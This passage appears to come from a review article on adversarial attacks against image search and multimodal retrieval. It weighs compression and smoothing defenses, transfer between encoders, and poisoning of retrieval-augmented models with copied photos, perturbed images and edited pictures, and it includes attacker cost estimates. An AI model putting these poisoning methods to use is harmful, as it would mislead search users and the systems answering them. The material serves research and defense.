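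Averaging does allow a mathematical guarantee. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, average a query photo's embedding over copies with random noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that the top result keeps the right class if the perturbation's total length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) is below

$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{d}{8}\right)$$

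Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and d is how much closer the query is to its nearest correct match than to its nearest wrong one. For embeddings of length one, d can't exceed 2, so r can't exceed 1.35σ. The largest σ in the experiments was 1, the full range from black to white, so r was at most 1.35. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by just 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, so the guarantee can't cover even that change, although the real protection may extend further than the proof. The guarantee also applies to altered queries and assumes that the gallery is clean.

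### Compression that redraws the picture

Learned compression has another possible benefit. JPEG leaves blocky artifacts at low quality, while a network can fill in missing detail that looks natural. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* tested whether codecs (compression programs) designed around what people notice would remove perturbations without confusing the classifier. It compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, on Imagenette. These are the accuracies after ten rounds of an iterative attack at 8/255:

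| Codec | ResNet-50, attack ignores codec | ResNet-50, attack includes codec | Vision transformer, attack ignores codec | Vision transformer, attack includes codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

The learned codecs were much better than JPEG at protecting the vision transformer from attacks designed without accounting for them. Most of that advantage disappeared when the attacker computed gradients through the codec. With ten classes, 20% accuracy is only twice the accuracy of random guessing.

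In *Keep It Real*, the same team (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that realism makes some codecs harder to attack. Realism here means how closely a codec's output as a whole resembles natural photographs. A realistic picture can still differ from its original. If compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic codec invents plausible new leaves, which may cover part of the perturbation.

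One codec, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so the team could change realism within the same network. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier behind it, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and exact gradients:

| Rounds of PGD | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
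| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism helped in every row, partly because the classifier was right on 62.0% of clean images at high realism and only 46.1% at low realism. But after 400 rounds at 4/255, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism, so realism also seems to make the attack itself harder.

The number of rounds matters just as much. Most of the paper's results come from ten-round attacks, while the planted hub in ImageBind took 1,000 rounds. At 8/255, increasing the rounds from ten to 400 removed nearly three quarters of the accuracy that remained after ten.

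### Do hard-to-compute gradients explain the result?

Like JPEG, a learned codec can look robust merely because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Räber and colleagues found this in Hyperprior, an older learned codec. After 400 attack rounds at 8/255 using the codec's true gradients, accuracy was still 79.2%. Replacing those gradients with random noise gave almost the same accuracy, 78.7%. When the attacker instead used gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

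CRDR at high realism behaved differently. Attacks at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 23.9% with its true gradients, 26.6% with the imitation network and 50.8% with a straight-through gradient, so the true gradients were evidently useful. The best attack used gradients from a less realistic setting of the same codec and reduced accuracy to 21.2%, which suggests that the true gradients were slightly misleading.

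At 16/255, the attack using the imitation network reduced accuracy to 8.0%, while the attack using the true gradients reduced it to 13.9%. Räber and colleagues take this as a sign that CRDR hides some of its gradients. A simpler explanation is that the imitation attack ran for 100 rounds and the ordinary attack for ten, according to their listed settings. In their separate test with 100 rounds, the true gradients reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

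The classifier's loss varied about six times as much around adversarial images with CRDR in place as without it, at both realism settings. So the codec makes the loss surface rougher for an attacker to search, but higher realism doesn't add to this, and hidden gradients probably don't explain why high realism does better than low. The use of too few rounds is a bigger reason to distrust the headline accuracies.

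Hidden gradients do explain an earlier finding in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* that compressing an image several times in a row greatly improved protection. Räber and colleagues put ten rounds of JPEG in front of a classifier and attacked at 8/255. Accuracy was 58.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all ten rounds, but 7.0% when they computed them through only one, close to the 5.5% for a single round of compression. An operator therefore gains very little from repeated compression if the attacker knows to compute gradients through only one round.

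None of these codec experiments used a search encoder or required the attack to reach a chosen target, so a realistic codec might protect an index better than these accuracies suggest.

### The cost to honest images and to a large index

The operator has to process every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 classified about 81% of clean images correctly without a codec, 70% after JPEG at quality 25 and 62% after CRDR at high realism. On the ten easy classes of Imagenette, the codecs barely reduced accuracy. Image search often depends on fine distinctions, such as between two similar products, so the ImageNet losses are probably the better guide. The transformations that weakened the ImageBind hub also reduced correct first-place results by 14.1% on average.

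Computing time rules out some defenses. The estimates below use the timings in these papers and the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B. They are rough, because the papers used different graphics cards and a search encoder may be slower than ResNet-50.

| Processing | Added time per image | Whole collection on one card |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 3 milliseconds | 7 months |
| ELIC or HiFiC | 9 milliseconds | 1.7 years |
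| CRDR | 15 milliseconds | 2.8 years |
| Encoding 500 random copies | 2.5 seconds | 460 years |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | over 36 seconds | over 6,600 years |
| *RetrievalGuard*, 100,000 noisy copies | 3 minutes | 33,000 years |

With 100 cards, CRDR would take about ten days, which would be feasible for a large search company. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, would take 66 years and might not be much safer. In a small test by Räber and colleagues, 100 attack rounds at 8/255 reduced accuracy to about 20% with one diffusion defense in place. The test began with 64 images and took two high-end cards two days.

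A learned codec gives attackers another network to target. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) perturbed photos so that four learned codecs rebuilt them as something resembling a different photo chosen by the attacker. In an index, this would have much the same effect as an image-scaling attack. The perturbations were large (about 20/255) and took 500 to 40,000 rounds. They also made the compressed files much bigger, by a factor of about 24 for one codec, and another codec failed to finish encoding within five minutes. An operator could treat such files as suspicious, but would also need a time limit to stop them from blocking the pipeline.

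Money may be better spent on changing the model than on changing the processing. Räber and colleagues tested eleven classifiers that had been trained on adversarial images. Without any codec, these correctly classified 39% to 51% of adversarial images at 8/255 and 76% to 81% of clean images. Adding CRDR lowered both figures for all eleven. Most of them are larger networks than ResNet-50, so the comparison with CRDR's 24% isn't entirely fair, but they resisted attacks better and lost less accuracy on clean images. An operator who can't retrain the encoder could apply the compute-heavy processing only to images that rank highly for an unusual number of unrelated queries. That would catch hubs with little extra computation, but would miss an image planted for a single query.

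## Does survival amount to a threat to live image search?

In most experiments so far, the attacker could compute gradients through the target's own encoder. Someone attacking a commercial search service usually can't, because the company doesn't reveal which encoder it runs. A planted image could survive every resize and recompression and still fail because the attacker optimised it for a different encoder. Attackers also have simpler ways to mislead a search system, and compression barely affects some of them.

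### Tests on working search services

Researchers have mostly tested live services by altering the query. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* did this with Google Images, *QAIR* with Bing Visual Search, and *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) with JD SnapShop, a product search on a Chinese shopping platform. Zhang and colleagues instead planted an image in an example application from Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings.

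| System | Image the attacker changed | Did the attack adjust to the results? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Images | Query photo | No | 62.85% of the original results disappeared |
| Bing Visual Search | Query photo | Yes, over 33 queries on average | Success on 98% of 1,000 photos |
| JD SnapShop | Query photo | Yes, over 200 queries | Five products moved into a chosen order |
| Pinecone example app | Planted image | No | First for 7.5% of queries, in the first five for 31.7% |

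The Google test added a universal perturbation to 100 photos of Oxford and Paris landmarks. The experimenters had no list of correct answers for Google's index, so they counted how many of the original results were missing from the new list. They report no test with random noise of the same strength, so it's unclear how much of the 62.85% loss the attack caused. Google probably has thousands of photos of a famous building that match a query about equally well, so a tiny change to the query could replace many of the results with others just as good.

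In the paper's benchmark tests, the closest thing to a noise control was a set of perturbations computed on untrained networks with random weights. These reduced retrieval quality by 5.5% with AlexNet and 1.7% with VGG-16, compared with 56.9% and 63.7% for perturbations computed on the trained networks. So a meaningless pattern does little harm to retrieval quality, but it might still reorder a long list of similar photos.

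Another benchmark result suggests that the Google figure overstates the harm. Perturbations computed on one type of network reduced retrieval quality on another type by only 8% to 24%. The attacker presumably knew no more about Google's encoder than about the second network, so many of the missing results may have been replaced by equally relevant ones. Some changes were harmful, though. For one photo, Google's suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree".

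*QAIR* has a similar problem, because in some of its examples the attack replaced the top results with other images that were still relevant to the query. The paper also warns that its altered photos may stop working on Bing after a few days because Microsoft updates the engine often. A planted image could also stop working whenever an operator re-encoded the collection with a new model.

JD SnapShop returns the 50 products most similar to a shopper's photo, and the order attack tries to rearrange a few chosen products within that list. It makes small trial changes to the photo and uses the resulting orders to estimate how to change it further. In the paper's demonstration, a perturbation of 1/255 was enough. In the early classifier tests, JPEG compression at quality 75 undid most of the damage from perturbations that faint. The order attack, however, could adapt to JD's processing because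 every result it received already reflected that processing. A second search API responded less to perturbations of 1/255, and the paper suggests different preprocessing may be the reason.

Altered queries are a limited threat to shoppers, since an attacker would have to intercept their photos first. They are more useful to someone who has copied a photo and doesn't want a reverse image search to find the original. That person can keep altering the copy until the original no longer appears in the results. But if they post the copy on a social network, the platform will process it, and anyone who checks it later will probably search with the processed version. The person altering the photo would therefore need to test copies that have been through that upload.

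The Pinecone test is closer to the seller's situation. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial hubs on OpenCLIP's ViT encoder and uploaded each one to the app, which uses a proprietary variant of CLIP. The gallery had 200 bird photos, and the queries were 5,724 others. On average, a hub ranked first for about 430 queries. It reached the first five for 31.7% of queries, far above the 2.5% or so expected from random ranking. That is about half the 61.0% that hubs achieved in a direct attack on OpenCLIP's encoder.

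A live index would be much harder to attack. Reaching the first five in a gallery of 201 images means ranking in the top 2.5%. In an index of a million, that is 25,000 images, far more than a user would scroll through. The hub also went straight into the app's gallery, without passing through a platform or crawler. The test does show that an attacker can plant a working hub without the exact encoder if they have a closely related one.

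### The unknown encoder

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues took four encoders, computed each hub on three of them and tested it on the fourth. These are the shares of text queries for which the hub ranked first:

| Encoder attacked | Attacker has this encoder | Attacker has only the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% |
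| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% |

The two high transfer rates are less impressive than they look because ImageBind extends OpenCLIP's ViT model to more kinds of input but keeps its core image encoder. An attacker with one model already has most of the other, so the attack is nearly white-box. The attack almost always failed on the other two encoders. In a gallery of about 5,000, the hub's typical rank was about 600 with AudioCLIP and 760 with ResNet-50. Both ranks are better than the 2,500 expected by chance, but far too low for a user to see the hub.

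Of the four encoders, ResNet-50 was the easiest to attack directly and the hardest to attack with images made using the other three. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't mean that an encoder is robust, and an operator who relies on it is relying on the encoder staying secret.

*FAIRP* found a similar barrier. When its attacker optimised images for one retrieval encoder and the system used another, a planted image reached the top three results for only 3% of queries. *FAIRP* suggests that encoders arrange their embeddings too differently for a perturbation's advantage to carry over from one to another.

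By a rough calculation, choosing the wrong encoder reduces this attacker's success far more than mild resizing does. In *FAIRP*'s test of mild resizing, 74% of attacks that had worked before still worked afterward. Multiplying that by the 3% transfer rate gives a combined rate of about 2.2%, while using the 76% transfer rate between related encoders gives 56%.

The 2.2% is only an illustration, because it combines two rates that measure different things. The 74% is the share of earlier successes that still produced a wrong answer, while the 3% counts retrievals, whether or not the answer changed. The rates may also depend on each other. An image that only just reaches third place with an unfamiliar encoder could lose that place after a small change, so it may survive processing less than 74% of the time. But perturbations that transfer might use coarse patterns that several encoders respond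 to, which survive compression better. The estimate would also be lower with heavier processing and might be higher with an adaptive attack.

An attacker who can't guess the encoder may still be able to query it. Some companies rent embeddings from a public service. Zhang and colleagues cite the retailer Wayfair, which uses Google's Vertex AI. An attacker could send images to the same service and keep the changes that raise the similarity to a target. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 queries per hub. Depending on the encoder, the hubs ranked first for 0.7% to 5.0% of text queries and in the first ten for 15% to 23%. The attack worked better than transfer on the two unrelated encoders, but it requires many queries per image.

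### Broader transfer with many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, achieved much broader transfer by using far more encoders. They computed a universal perturbation of at most 12/255 with a pool of 64 public CLIP-type encoders. Running all 64 at every step would be slow, so they used 16 at a time, favouring those the perturbation had fooled least. They tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool.

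With a pool of 64 encoders, the perturbation reduced correct first-place results in text-to-image search by 65.8% on average. The reduction was 34.5% with one encoder, 58.8% with 16 and 65.7% with 32, so doubling the pool from 32 to 64 hardly helped.

These figures describe damage to a whole collection, because the experiment perturbed every image in it. Someone who uploads to a search service controls only their own images, and could use the perturbation to make those harder to find. That might appeal to an artist who wants people to see their work without search engines indexing it properly, but it wouldn't help the seller, who wants to be found.

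Huang and colleagues also made targeted versions, meant to bring any image closer to a chosen text. They added each one to a random photo in a gallery of 3,900 and searched for the text. With the pool of 64 encoders, the photo's average rank was 167.5, compared with about 1,950 by chance. This suggests that most of these photos would not appear on the first page of results, even before any compression. Some may still have ranked high, because a few very poor ranks can raise the average a lot.

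The same perturbations were much more successful in classification. The target text scored higher than every genuine label for all the images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for 57.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. A targeted attack gets harder as the number of competing candidates grows, and a search index has many more than either dataset. A perturbation computed for one photo with the same 64 encoders might make that photo rank higher, since a universal perturbation has to work on any photo.

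Attackers don't have to do this work themselves, because Huang and colleagues published a collection of ready-made universal perturbations. They also tested visible patches, which cover part of the image and can change the pixels there by any amount. One patch, computed using all 64 encoders, eliminated 99.9% of correct first-place results. Transfer between encoders is a much smaller obstacle for attackers who don't mind the patch being noticed, at least when the goal is to cause damage.

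### Cheaper ways to mislead a search

The best argument against worrying about perturbations is that attackers don't need them. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an attack that uses gradients with one that doesn't. Both targeted a system that answers questions about photos, using the same collection of records as *FAIRP*. The attacker planted five records for each of 50 questions.

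In the simple version, the attacker copied the user's photo and paired it with text that repeated the question and then gave false information. This required no access to the encoder. The search returned planted records every time, and the models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average.

In the other version, an image generator made a picture that matched the false text. The attacker then perturbed it by up to 32/255 so that its record would match the user's question and photo. The search returned planted records 97% of the time, and the models gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases. This version was slightly less effective than copying, even though it required full access to the encoder and about 400 rounds of optimisation per image.

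Ordinary compression and resizing do not protect against the copied photo because they barely change its embedding. It still matches the user's photo, as any harmless copy would.

To use the copying attack, the attacker has to know which photo the user will submit, which is realistic for a famous picture but not for a snapshot someone has just taken. Removing duplicates from the collection weakened this attack but not the gradient-based one. The attacker also has to control the text, and in *FAIRP*'s tests, attacks that relied on false text mostly failed once the system wrote its own captions.

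Liu and colleagues also planted generated pictures without perturbing them. The search returned those records only 1% of the time, or 5% when the text included the user's question. With the perturbation, the rate was 97%. The perturbation is therefore worth the effort when an attacker wants people to see a particular picture, such as an advertisement for their own product, and so can't simply use a copy of the user's photo instead.

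### Editing what the picture shows

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also needs no false text. The attacker takes a genuine photo that would answer a question and edits one visible detail so that the photo supports a wrong answer. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, for example, an attacker could change the foot and leave the rest of the bird alone. The photo still matches the question, and an automatic caption is unlikely to mention the toes.

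One model plans the edit, an image-editing model carries it out, and the first model then checks whether the new picture supports the wrong answer. Both models are open and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The first attempt produced a usable picture for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%. The attacker needs no access to the target's encoder or to the model that answers.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of these pictures, one at a time, in collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photos. In the largest collections, the search returned the edited picture first and the model gave the attacker's answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the models and the collection. Counting questions without a usable picture as failures would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%.

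These rates are far above the 2.2% estimated for a perturbed image on an unfamiliar encoder, and compression should matter less. Once the model had the picture, colour changes worked best, misleading it in 86.9% of cases, and object replacements misled it in 83.0%. Changes this large should remain visible in a thumbnail. A small change, such as an extra toe, might not, and edits to the number of things worked in only 58.0% of cases even without extra processing.

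However, the edited pictures had little competition, because the collections consisted of everyday photos, most of them probably unrelated to the questions. A live index would often contain the original photo and many others of the same subject. In a sample of 180 pairs, the edit barely changed most embeddings, so the original would score almost the same as the edited copy and might outrank it. If the search returned both, the model would also have evidence for the right answer. When Liang and colleagues gave models three pictures instead of one, the attack's success rate fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the extra pictures came from the same general collection.

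Visible edits also can't change facts that a photo doesn't show, such as when a house was built or who made an artwork. *FAIRP* classified 801 of its 1,000 questions as being about such facts. A perturbation can push useful evidence out of the results for these questions, although *FAIRP*'s attacker can't choose which wrong answer follows. *FAIRP* also estimates that planning, making and checking a visible edit costs several times as much as its own perturbations.

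### When a perturbation might pay

An attack can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success earns g, the attacker makes a profit on average when

$$p\,g > c$$

To break even at a 2.2% success rate, an attacker has to earn about 45 times the cost of an attempt from each success, while at 56% less than twice the cost is enough. Computing power is probably a small part of that cost, since Liu and colleagues needed less than a minute per image on a professional graphics card. Accounts, uploads and the risk of a ban may cost more.

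Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If attempts were independent and each had a 2.2% chance of success, 31 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. Attempts that all target the same query and encoder probably aren't independent, because whatever stops one image is likely to stop the others. An attacker would do better to optimise images for different encoders.

Zhang and colleagues argue that real systems use a fairly small set of public encoders, so an attacker can often guess the right family. Among the models that Huang and colleagues tested, for example, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same OpenAI image encoder, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 share another. But these models chat about images rather than search for them, and large search companies may well train their own encoders. A small shop that builds its search from open-source parts is more likely to use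 an encoder that the attacker can download.

A hub aimed at a narrow set of captions can be very effective with the right encoder. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and aimed hubs at single groups. These hubs ranked first for every caption in the group, even though the gallery contained the photos the captions described. Hubs aimed at all captions containing a given word ranked first for only 28.6% of them, because captions that share a word can describe very different scenes. When the attacker had access to ImageBind and the target was OpenCLIP, the rates were still 100% and 26.1%. None of these images went through a web pipeline before they were tested.

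Images aimed at narrow targets are also harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense called querybank normalisation, which keeps a set of typical queries, finds images that rank highly for unusually many of them, and lowers those images' scores. It reduced the general hub's first-place rate from 85.1% to zero, but only from 100% to 95.3% for hubs aimed at one group of captions. The defense also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to update its calculations whenever the collection changes. A variant more than 100 times faster let the general hub into the first ten results for 45.2% of queries.

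Spammers therefore face a trade-off. A hub that appears in thousands of searches earns more per upload but stands out in the logs, while one that appears only for a rival's brand earns less but could go unnoticed for a long time. *FAIRP* also tested an intermediate attack, with 75 planted images shared across 25 categories of questions. This attack worked on 51.6% of eligible queries on average, compared with 77.6% when each query had its own images.

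How much a live service depends on pixels also matters. *FAIRP* took images it had optimised for one collection and planted them in another, where the queries were text only. It then varied how much of each record's embedding came from the image and how much from the caption. The table gives the share of queries for which at least one planted image reached the first three results:

| Weight of the image | UniIR | SigLIP | CLIP |
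|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 80.9% |
| 50% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 27.3% |

Giving captions equal weight removed most of the effect of an otherwise very strong attack, in which the attacker had the right encoder in every case. A web search engine that also considers the surrounding page or the site's reputation would probably be even harder to mislead with pixels alone. An attacker who writes their own page can add misleading text, but that is ordinary spam, which search companies already try to filter.

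These results all come from researchers' own experiments, which can't show how often anyone attempts such an attack for profit. Real attacks would be hard to recognise because ordinary images also appear in searches where they don't belong. Checking a suspect image for an unstable embedding would reveal many simple perturbations, but one adapted to evade the check could be mistaken for an ordinary search error.
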